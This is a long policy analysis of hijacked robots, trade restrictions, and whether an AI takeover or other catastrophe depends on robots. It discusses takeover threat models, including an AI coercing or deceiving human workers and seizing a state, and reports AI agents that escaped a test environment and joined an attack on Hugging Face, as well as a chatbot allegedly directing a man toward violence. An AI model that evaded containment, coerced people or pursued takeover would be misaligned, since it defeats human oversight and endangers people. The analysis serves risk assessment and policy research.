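Multiplying the harm a successful attack would cause by the probability of such an attack gives the expected harm. In an invented example, 20,000 humanoids are in use and 10,000 of them depend on one server. An attacker hijacks all 10,000 through that server. Each hijacked robot causes 0.01 injuries an hour, and operators need six hours to stop them, so the attack injures 600 people. If the manufacturer had divided these robots equally among ten separately secured servers, an attacker who broke into one would reach 1,000 robots and injure 60 people. With a single server, if people at each site could stop all 10,000 robots within 15 minutes, the attack would injure 25 people.

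| Measure | Robots in use | Share reachable | Harm per robot-hour | Time until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import bar | Slower growth | Lower for barred makers, possibly higher for others | Little direct change | No change |
| Security standard | Little change | Lower if it requires separate keys and servers | No change | Shorter if it requires monitoring |
| Local-only operation | Little change | Much lower | No change | Longer if operators lose a remote stop |
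| Physical off switch | No change | No change | No change | Much shorter if someone is nearby |
| Specialised design | Possibly higher | Lower if makers use different systems | Lower | No change |
| Ban on combinations of capabilities | Fewer of the most capable | No direct change | Lower | No change |

Harm can grow faster than the number of robots reached, although the formula treats the two as proportional. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates an attack that stops many cars where they are. Stopped cars can line up across all the lanes and block the road. For a two-lane road one kilometre long, the paper's formula gives a 64% chance of a blockage with six disabled cars per lane and 22% with three, so halving the number of cars cuts the chance by about two thirds.

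In the researchers' model of Manhattan, more than 95% of streets stayed connected when fewer than about 2,500 cars were disabled, although in one run that number blocked over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood south of Central Park. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces. The researchers suggest dividing vehicles among separate networks so that one hack cannot disable enough of them to do this. A stopped humanoid is a much smaller obstacle than a car, but the same reasoning would apply to robots that a hospital or a port cannot work without.

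Local-only operation, with no outside connection, does the most to reduce the share of robots that an attacker can reach. Owners then have to install patches by hand, and many will not. Local-only operation also does not protect robots from each other if they share a factory network. TechRadar points out that an infected workstation could reach the robots around it unless the factory separates its networks.

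An off switch must work without the robot's main computer, since a hijacker may control that computer. This rules out the software-controlled stop that the Siemens team used for the G1. The remaining option is to cut the power, which makes a humanoid fall, so people would need to be able to press the switch from a safe distance.

Stopping robots from a distance takes longer because officials have to understand the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by AI agents acting without human direction. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought existing capabilities would be insufficient. These opinions were formed in a game, but they support the case for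 an off switch at each site, because a warehouse worker can use one without knowing who is behind the attack.

Owners may still hesitate. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical munitions factory that removes 100 compromised humanoids and then produces nothing for weeks while it brings back human workers. Recorded Future sells security intelligence and benefits from such worries, but it sensibly advises companies to plan for the emergency removal of their robots and to know the cost in advance.

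### What excluding foreign robots changes

The case for a ban based on country of origin depends on the manufacturer's privileged access. A company that sends out software updates could use them to hijack its robots without finding a security flaw, and its government may be able to force it to do so. An ordinary security standard does little about this, because it can keep outsiders away from the update server but still has to let the manufacturer in. If officials distrust the manufacturer itself, excluding its robots is a direct remedy.

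Unitree's older Go1 robot dog had a hidden remote-access service that was either a backdoor or a design failure. The difference is central for a government choosing a policy, because a robot's origin is relevant only if the flaw was deliberate. Recorded Future says the difference doesn't matter, which is true for the dog's owner.

American companies make such mistakes too. The researcher who found a flaw in the cloud service of SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company, watched one region of the service for a day and saw about 674,000 vacuums that appeared to have the relevant command feature. He did not take them over and tested only two vacuums of his own, but the flaw could have reached about a hundred times as many robots as the DJI flaw. The FCC's test would count a Shark vacuum as foreign if the company built it abroad, but building it in the United States would not have fixed the cloud service.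 Spain's cybersecurity agency has also reported serious flaws, for which it knew of no fix, in a robot dog from Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that supplies armed forces. Exploiting those flaws requires access to the robot's local network, so they are weaker evidence of a mass hijacking risk.

The bar also leaves robots already in use in place and lets their number grow. According to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), two of the three security reports that officials cited concern Unitree robots, and one covers the G1. The G1 is still on sale, so American buyers can get a model that researchers have hijacked, but they cannot get a more secure successor unless it wins an exemption. Unitree can patch the G1's software, and the FCC might also let it fix a hardware flaw, since the agency has routinely granted waivers for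 such changes to routers, according to the law firm Wiley.

Fewer suppliers could make the largest possible attack worse. Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the robots, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its update server. If a bar leaves only two equal suppliers with the same 1% chance, the expected number of hijacked robots stays the same, but one break-in now reaches half of all robots instead of a tenth. If harm rises faster than the number of hijacked robots, as in the traffic simulation, the expected damage increases. A bar could instead reduce concentration, because Unitree already dominates sales of research humanoids and a closed market might attract several American rivals. Nobody can tell yet which will happen.

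A security standard can apply to all of these robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require that malicious interference with a control system not create a hazard, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化* (2026). Vermeer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers, especially foreign ones, might have to meet set standards before selling in the United States. They also want the country to counter Chinese dominance of the industry, so they treat security tests and industrial policy as complementary.

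A standard could also limit the manufacturer's own access by requiring every update to carry a second digital signature from the robot's operator or an independent laboratory, so that no manufacturer could change a whole fleet alone. This would slow urgent patches, and a reviewer might miss a well-hidden backdoor. Excluding distrusted manufacturers is still safer for a military base, where even a small chance of sabotage is unacceptable. For shops and warehouses, a second signature, separate keys and a working off switch would probably reduce the risk more than a ban on new foreign models, especially if the government also applied these requirements to robots already in use.

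## Whether catastrophe depends on robots

A hijacker can take over only the robots that people have already bought, but an AI system acting on its own might have other ways to cause a disaster. Restrictions that slow the spread of robots could postpone a catastrophe if AI needs robots to cause one, but may not delay it if AI can do so without them.

### The argument that takeover needs robots

The argument has five steps:

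1. AI systems need chips, data centres and power plants, all of which wear out.
2. People do most of the physical work of repairing and replacing them.
3. An AI that killed these people, or lost their cooperation, would soon stop running.
4. It could last without them only if machines did their work, including the work of building more machines.
5. Robots are the likeliest machines for this, so a lasting AI takeover has to wait for enough capable robots.

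At the start of 2026, Cotra defined the end point, a self-sufficient AI population, as a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It might grow at first by making its software more efficient. After that it would have to mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations for them. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

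Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people still staff every power station, the AI population is not self-sufficient. Robot restrictions could therefore matter, because they affect how many machines are in place when a capable AI arrives. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as fast as they can, and she doubts that rules, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the AI is good enough. In one small test of this, the American import bar affected the chip maker Intel, but the FCC granted the company a waiver within three months.

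The third step is the weakest because it treats killing people and losing their cooperation as the only possibilities. Human rulers rarely know how to run a power plant, and they stay in power because the people who do know keep coming to work. An AI could try to keep people working through pay, threats or deception. Cotra accepts that an AI could plausibly take over and keep control while people still did key physical tasks, and she warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient before adopting safeguards.

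Cotra has also proposed weaker milestones. One is based on how many people an AI population still needs and whether they need any special skill. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions. An AI that depends on a million people has to keep something like a society on its side, while one that depends on a few hundred could manage with coerced workers or willing defectors.

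Another set of milestones, from Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is based on how much output an industry would lose if people stopped working in it. Farming would lose all of it, because tractors do not harvest crops unaided. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Cotra applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories and power. She expects research to reach all three levels first, because production also requires enough robots and other machines.

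### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Part of the gap comes from hands. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can lift an object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that nobody yet has sensors good enough to record what human touch depends on. Others reply that driverless cars make up for weak cameras with lidar and radar, and that robot hands might combine sensors in a similar way. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay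 series on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, supports her view by arguing that an AI able to do any remote job could probably operate a robot too.

If Cotra is right, a restriction on robot bodies would do little at first, because the main shortage is of capable control models. It would matter more once those models existed and there were too few robots for them to control. It could also slow the development of control models. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a call for funding applications to study the field, the research group Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects train on roughly 1% of the computing power that leading models use elsewhere. Data appears to be the scarce input, and much of it comes from robots.

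Lee's stronger argument is that robots need repair too often. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need mending after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, even if factories can make millions like it. The problem is worse if robots have to be self-sufficient, because they would also have to do the repairs. If every robot breaks down once a week and each repair takes 20 hours of robot work, the robots spend about 12% of their time repairing one another. If each repair takes 200 hours, including making the spare parts, they cannot keep up, because a week has only 168 hours.

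Two cases make Lee cautious about how quickly robots will become widespread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's wheeled food-delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but they still aren't. Waymo's software handled 99% of driving situations correctly about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. He therefore allows 10 to 20 years between a humanoid that works as well as a person and a population of 100 million to a billion humanoids. At the rate of the first half of 2026, about 44,000 a year by Counterpoint's count, factories would need more than 2,000 years to build 100 million. Both forecasts depend on how fast that rate grows.

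The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply, but weaker for the thousands of dull industries that supply them, as Collier pointed out, because automating each one is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work in those industries.

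Lee's examples are better evidence about ordinary markets than about an economy in which AI companies are desperate for more chips. But they show that good prototypes are a poor guide to timing, and Cotra's forecast requires several hard things to go well at once. Her ten-year median for full self-sufficiency therefore looks early, but Lee's fifty-year timeline gives too little weight to what much more capable AI could do for robot design.

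They are closer on the weaker milestone. Lee thinks a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone. He thinks it would need tens of millions of people, not a few thousand, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot gets stuck and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole. His figure rules out a secret arrangement, but not an open one in which people work for an AI because they are paid or afraid.

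Lee and Cotra also watch different machines. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign because he expects fixed arms and driverless vehicles to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. Cotra would count any automation of mines, power stations and chip factories as a warning sign. A restriction on humanoids affects the machines that matter most if Lee is right, but if Cotra is right, the American and Chinese rules both miss much of the problem because they leave out fixed robots.

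### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar connect robots more directly to when a takeover could happen. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they argue that once robots can build robot factories, physical production could grow faster and faster. Many routes to AI takeover involve an AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure, so all else equal, faster growth would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner.

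Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in three stages. AI first directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras. Robots then replace the workers, and very small machines eventually replace the robots. The first stage needs no new robots, so even a perfect ban on them would leave it intact. They estimate that better-directed workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by about twelve, which they round to ten.

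The expected order of events also makes catastrophe less dependent on today's robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid growth in AI's intellectual abilities to start before the industrial growth and to run faster. If the most dangerous AI arrives in that earlier period, robots will still be scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, described to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez how superintelligent AI might then get its robots. Governments or companies would convert car factories, as they did for wartime production, and the AI would steer early robots through the welding and assembly. Until there were enough robots, unskilled workers might do the work, taking instructions by phone. In this scenario, the number of robots already in warehouses makes little difference compared with a country's supply of motors, gears and car factories. Only China's controls on joints affect any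 of that supply.

### Routes that need no robots

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the AI he worries about as having no body. It works through a computer, which it can use to direct people, order materials and operate existing robots or laboratory equipment. It can therefore use people to do many kinds of physical work.

AI systems can already sometimes persuade people to act for them. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. The institute, a new charity that raises money for research on robot safety, argues that a robot would have removed the need for a human accomplice. But the man gave up and went home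 because no truck came, and a robot would have had no truck to destroy either. The institute concedes that it is currently easier for an AI system to get a person to do something than to do it with a robot. An AI system that could pay people would have even more of them to choose from, because someone hired to collect a parcel need not know what it is for.

AI's cyberattack abilities have advanced fastest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its coming model Astra. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra at that level in *Path to Astra*.

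AI agents had already broken into real systems by then. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. None of this came near a catastrophe, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. But they coordinated and escaped a test environment without using robots, and no robot has done as much without a network connection.

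An AI that wants to survive is limited in how far it can take a cyberattack. If it brings down the power grid, it may switch itself off, because data centres need electricity to run, while people can live without it for a while. This limit does not apply to a human attacker who uses AI, or to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival.

Disease has no such limit, because it doesn't damage machines. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's paper on hijacked robots, and two colleagues examined whether AI could kill every human being. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* explains that nuclear weapons probably couldn't do it, because people are too numerous and spread out. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone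 it reached, but communities would isolate themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and keep quiet, and continue operating after society collapsed in order to kill the survivors. Robots matter for the last requirement, since somebody or something has to reach the communities that hid. A catastrophe that kills most people but not all doesn't have that requirement. People with AI help could make and release a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory, and no robot restriction would affect them.

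The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could carry out its plan over any length of time. The reply is fair, and the question becomes whether an AI could take and hold control without robots. If it can hold power for decades with human workers, it can also have them build the robots.

Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but it could bring every other danger forward. Cotra expects the resulting AI to learn new skills, including operating robots, from far less data than today's models need. If so, keeping robot data scarce, one of the main ways a robot restriction might slow AI, would no longer work. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on its page of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2023) that its Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated research. It added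 that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult.

An AI might also seize a state first and build robots afterwards. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a LessWrong essay, describes an AI that gains power in one country by advising a puppet politician or through a staged coup. The AI then has robots build more robots, preferably underground, and finally attacks other countries with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The essay allows about a year for building the robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It gives no calculation for this figure, which is hard to reconcile with its own requirement that the new infrastructure grow to the size of the world economy.

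In this sequence, the plan is vulnerable while the robots are being built. A country that suddenly built robots on such a scale would attract attention, and other countries could attack before it finished. Export controls on joints and machine tools might lengthen that period if the country had to import them. An import ban would not lengthen it, because a government under an AI's influence could repeal the ban.

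### What developers' safety frameworks cover

AI developers' own lists of dangerous capabilities also concern routes to catastrophe that don't require robots. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, which name the levels of capability that call for stronger protections. The three best-known developers' lists contain no threshold for robotics.

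Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the basis of its approach. The company also studies several other risks but has not set thresholds for them. The closest to Cotra's concern is what OpenAI calls autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running. But such a model would run on computers that people maintain, so it could spread widely and still be far from self-sufficient.

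Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. DeepMind's manipulation threshold is the closest in these lists to a threshold for recruiting people to do physical work. It concerns models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

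Google does have safety rules for robots, but their purpose is to prevent local injury. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards that together prevent accidents. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about their surroundings. Its documentation refers readers to the general Gemini 3.5 Flash model for known limitations and acceptable use.

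The omission is defensible for now, because robots are still clumsy and a threshold for a model's planning or hacking skills would catch many dangers before the model was put in a robot. But self-sufficiency depends on how many machines work in mines, power stations and chip factories, which can't be measured by testing a single model. A developer's model could pass every evaluation while customers gave machines the last jobs that still needed people. None of METR's twelve companies specialises in robots, so a threshold that only those companies adopted would not cover most humanoid makers.

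### Which catastrophes need robots

The LessWrong essay concludes that an AI would not need robots to rule over people or to kill everyone, itself included. It would need independent machines only to survive without people. The catastrophic threshold in the debate about delay covers both mass death and a lasting loss of human control, so whether robots are necessary depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Are robots necessary? | What robots would change |
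|---|---|---|
| Mass death | No | They could work in laboratories or reach isolated survivors |
| Lasting loss of human control | No, if people keep doing the physical work | They would reduce the number of people whose cooperation counts |
| An AI population that continues without people | Yes, or some other machine that does the same work | They would make it possible |

Robots are irrelevant to the most worrying route to mass death, in which people release a pathogen that AI helped them make. They could help in other cases, and *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* mentions robots that run biological laboratories on their own or carry out targeted attacks on world leaders. Either would take far fewer machines than an army. Extinction is harder to cause than mass death, and comes close to requiring robots or people who keep obeying orders.

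Opinions should differ most about loss of control. An AI that governs through people remains open to strikes, sabotage and disobedience, so its rule might not last. Each job that a robot takes over removes one chance to resist. Nobody knows how many such chances a stable takeover could tolerate, and robots might determine whether people lose control for a decade or permanently.

An AI population without people would need machines, but not necessarily humanoids or even robots. Cotra sees another path, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and produces tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee doubts this would happen quickly and thinks it could take decades. If such machines came first, restrictions on robot joints, legs and control models would not stop them.

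An AI that wants to outlive humanity would therefore need robots to take over, but catastrophe in general does not require them. Many of the worst outcomes could happen while robots are still rare.

### Armed robots and the cooperation of soldiers

Military robots need separate treatment because they could replace the people whose refusal has often stopped a coup. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officers can warn the government. As a hypothetical example, if a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and each independently has a 1% chance of warning the authorities beforehand, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If ten people commanding robots can do the same job, that chance is about 90%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the actual difference is smaller, but the group of ten would still be more likely to keep the plan secret.

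Robots would help an AI seize power in the same way they would help a human plotter. Once AI production reaches supremacy, Cotra expects every country to rely wholly on an automated military, and she thinks AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to. The Physical AI Safety Institute makes a similar point about people, arguing that whoever controls a large number of capable robots would be very hard to remove. Robots are not necessary for a coup either, since coups have succeeded for centuries without them, but they would make one possible for someone with hardly any supporters.

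Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that commanders do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but may have little choice if an enemy's machines react faster. He worries about losing human judgement. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly concluded that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and Scharre asks whether an AI in his place would have shown the same judgement.

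Robot forces could also protect a government. Robots under its control might stop a mutiny, and less capable AI with robots might help defend against a more dangerous AI system. Whether this protection outweighs the danger depends on who can give the robots orders and how many people have to agree to those orders.

Existing policies and proposals deal mostly with individual attacks. The Pentagon's policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people. These rules could save civilians in a war but would do less against a coup, because the person who approves each attack may be leading the coup.

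Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden address that problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They want military AI to follow the law whoever gives the order, to be independently checked for hidden loyalties, and to be under divided control so that no small group can command all the systems. Dividing control seems the most practical measure, since governments already do it with nuclear weapons. A test for hidden loyalties would be valuable, but nobody has a reliable one yet. The ban that RAND researchers propose on armed, AGI-enabled robots covers civilian uses but not military ones.

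Trade restrictions barely limit any of this. Neither the American ban nor the House defence bill would limit how many American-made robots the army buys, and China's licences do not limit what Chinese companies sell to the Chinese military. A government that wanted an army without soldiers could build one at home without breaking any of these rules.

### How much risk existing robots add

Robots would help a takeover in some cases and be unnecessary in others, so the practical question is how much difference they make. *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, asks this about a hypothetical world in which trillions of robots work in factories and homes before anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person. The writer had found arguments from Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, two prominent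 thinkers on AI risk, that AI could take over without such robots, but neither had estimated how much the robots would add to the risk. The question had received no answers by 4 September.

A simple product shows what an answer would have to estimate:

added risk = chance of a takeover attempt × chance that it would fail without robots × chance that robots turn the failure into a success

Suppose the chance of an attempt is 10%, and robots would make half of the attempts that would otherwise fail succeed. If 90% of attempts would fail without robots, the robots add 4.5 percentage points of risk. If only 20% would fail, because the AI has so many other routes, they add 1 point. The robots thus matter most when the AI is only moderately capable. A far more capable AI could probably use people until it had built its own machines. This calculation doesn't include the possibility that an AI might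 be more willing to try if it saw millions of robots it could use.

Robots would probably let some attempts succeed that would otherwise fail. They could guard data centres and keep the power on, as the question's writer suggests. Robots already in place would also let an AI skip the conspicuous year of construction described in the LessWrong essay, when its enemies could most easily stop it. The essay lists a world with a robot in every household among the few substitutes for nanotechnology in a sudden attack. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who call for more research on the safety of physical AI, warn that giving AI a body may make it much harder to shut off.

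Nearly all of this depends on robots that are numerous, reliable and able to do skilled work. Humanoid robots are still few in 2026, and most do no ordinary work. An AI that seized all of them could not keep a single power station running. Removing them would therefore lower the risk of takeover very little, unless it also delayed the much better and more numerous robots that may follow.

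## How to estimate the delay a restriction buys

A restriction can delay better and more numerous robots for years without delaying a catastrophe at all. How long it delays the catastrophe depends on what else the catastrophe requires and how quickly robot production recovers. The model below is only an illustration, and its dates and percentages are made up unless a source appears beside them.

### The last input and the first route

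A route is one way a catastrophe could happen, such as a takeover by an AI that relies on robots, or a disease that someone engineers with AI's help. Each route needs several inputs and opens only when the last of them is ready. The world reaches the catastrophic threshold when the first route opens:

date a route opens = latest date among its inputs

date of the threshold = earliest date among the routes

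Suppose the robot route needs both enough robot bodies, which are ready in 2034, and good enough control models, which are ready in 2037. The route then opens in 2037. A restriction that delays the bodies by two years gains nothing, because they are still ready a year before the control models. A five-year delay moves the opening to 2039, which gains only two years, because the bodies would have lacked good enough control models for the first three years anyway.

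If the disease route opens in 2032, neither hold gains any time. If it opens in 2038, the five-year hold gains one year instead of two.

Nobody knows these dates, so an estimate has to average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that bodies are the last input by a wide margin and, independently, a 40% chance that no other route opens first. A two-year hold then gains two years in 12% of cases. If it gains nothing in the rest, the average gain is about three months.

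### Robot numbers that double

Bodies are "ready" when there are enough of them, so the next step is to model their number. Suppose it doubles every d years. A restriction cuts supply by a share s, and leakage l is the share of that cut which smuggling, other suppliers or domestic production replaces. The delay is the time the remaining supply needs to grow back to where it would have been:

delay = d × log2(1 / (1 − s(1 − l)))

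The logarithm is the number of doublings lost. If the supply of robots doubles every year, a 50% cut causes a delay of one year. A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the supply, which takes 3.3 years to recover. But if half of that 90% leaks back, 55% of the supply remains and the delay falls by almost three quarters, to about 0.9 years.

A restriction could also slow growth in the number of robots. Suppose a catastrophe needs ten thousand times as many robots as exist today, which takes 13.3 doublings. Lengthening each doubling from 1 year to 1.25 years adds 3.3 years, as much as a permanent 90% cut with no leakage. The slowdown has to last the whole period to produce that delay. If the government repeals the rule after four years, the number of robots will have doubled 3.2 times instead of 4, and the delay is about 10 months.

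Several of these assumptions are doubtful. The formula treats the cut as a fixed share of all supply, but a real rule covers certain machines in certain countries and doesn't affect those already in use. It also treats growth as smooth, although production may stall when a part runs short and then jump when a new factory opens.

The formula also omits costs. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) assumes that manufacturing costs fall by about 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy. A 90% cut in production would then leave robots about twice as expensive as they would have been, because manufacturers would have missed 3.3 doublings. Fewer people would buy robots at that price, which would make the delay longer than the formula gives. Higher prices would also attract new suppliers, which would shorten the delay.

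### How fast robot production could grow

The formula needs a doubling time, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates one for each type of robot. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output had been doubling every 6 months. They also made 81,000 quadrupeds, with output doubling every 10 months. Output of older types grows more slowly, doubling about every eight years for robot arms (570,000 units) and every three and a half years for wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuums.

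Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and because most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. The trend has continued so far. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. That is a doubling time of just over six months. But the same firm forecasts 60,000 for all of 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which implies a doubling time of almost 16 months.

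Disagreement over how many humanoids exist has a limited effect on the estimate. The highest count for the first half of 2026 is about twice the lowest, a difference of roughly six months' growth at the current pace.

Current trends say little about growth once AI can do most physical work, so some researchers estimate that separately. In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar start from the last doubling of the world's robots, which took six years, and then ask how fast robots could double if they built one another. They use two methods:

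- American manufacturers produced goods in 2022 worth nearly half the value of their factories and machines. At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might make this two to four times faster.
- A humanoid that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do about $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. The expense of building new factories quickly lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one.

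Both methods point to about a year, though the note elsewhere gives "a few years". A more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) produces a similar figure. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into more machines. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

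The agreement offers limited reassurance because Binder's method and Forethought's first method both compare American output with American capital. Both also assume that AI can already do the work, so they estimate the growth rate after the control model problem is solved, not when it will be solved.

At the fast extreme, a commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online forum post, guesses that factories would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Production would have to double every 25 days to reach that from the 2026 rate of about 44,000 a year. The guess has no calculation behind it, but it helps show how the delay shrinks when production grows this fast.

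| Growth | Doubling time | Delay from a 50% cut | 90% cut, half leaked | 90% cut, no leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All robots, last doubling (Forethought) | 6 years | 6 years | 5.2 years | 20 years |
| Automated economy, half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months | 20 months | 17 months | 5.5 years |
| Fully automated production (Forethought, Binder) | About 1 year | 1 year | 10 months | 3.3 years |
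| Humanoids, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| Guess for the year after superintelligence | 25 days | 25 days | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |

The same cut causes less delay when growth is faster. This matters because Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

If growth speeds up only because there are more robots to build robots, an early cut permanently sets the whole process back by the time it takes to replace the lost robots at today's slow pace. But if growth speeds up because AI is improving anyway, factories can replace the lost robots later at the faster pace. A loss of 3.3 doublings then causes a delay of about three months if robots are doubling every month. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI's intellectual abilities to take off before robot production does, so the second case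 is probably more accurate at first.

### What limits robots now

In 2026 the main limit on AI-driven robots appears to be the control models and the data for training them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed the best available robot of any shape on 14 tasks. In February, only two had reached full commercial use: picking varied items in a warehouse and underwater inspection. Two more were in pilot use, and the other ten were still in the laboratory stage.

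Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, a robot's ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining. For example, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key but did not show it opening a different lock. Speed matters less because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day.

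Data, rather than computing power, is the constraint, since control models use only about 1% as much computing power as leading models in other fields. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the largest robot-specific training effort used about 10^23 operations, while xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as many. If data becomes less scarce, developers could quickly use a lot of spare computing power.

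Whether restricting robot bodies can slow the development of control models therefore depends on how many bodies it takes to collect the data. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* lists this as an open question, along with whether selling more robots gives a company more data and so helps it build better ones. One result suggests that a modest number may be enough for some tasks. Physical Intelligence trained a robot to tidy bedrooms with data from about 104 homes, and it did almost as well in unfamiliar homes as a model trained in those homes. A company can equip about that many homes for research without selling any robots.

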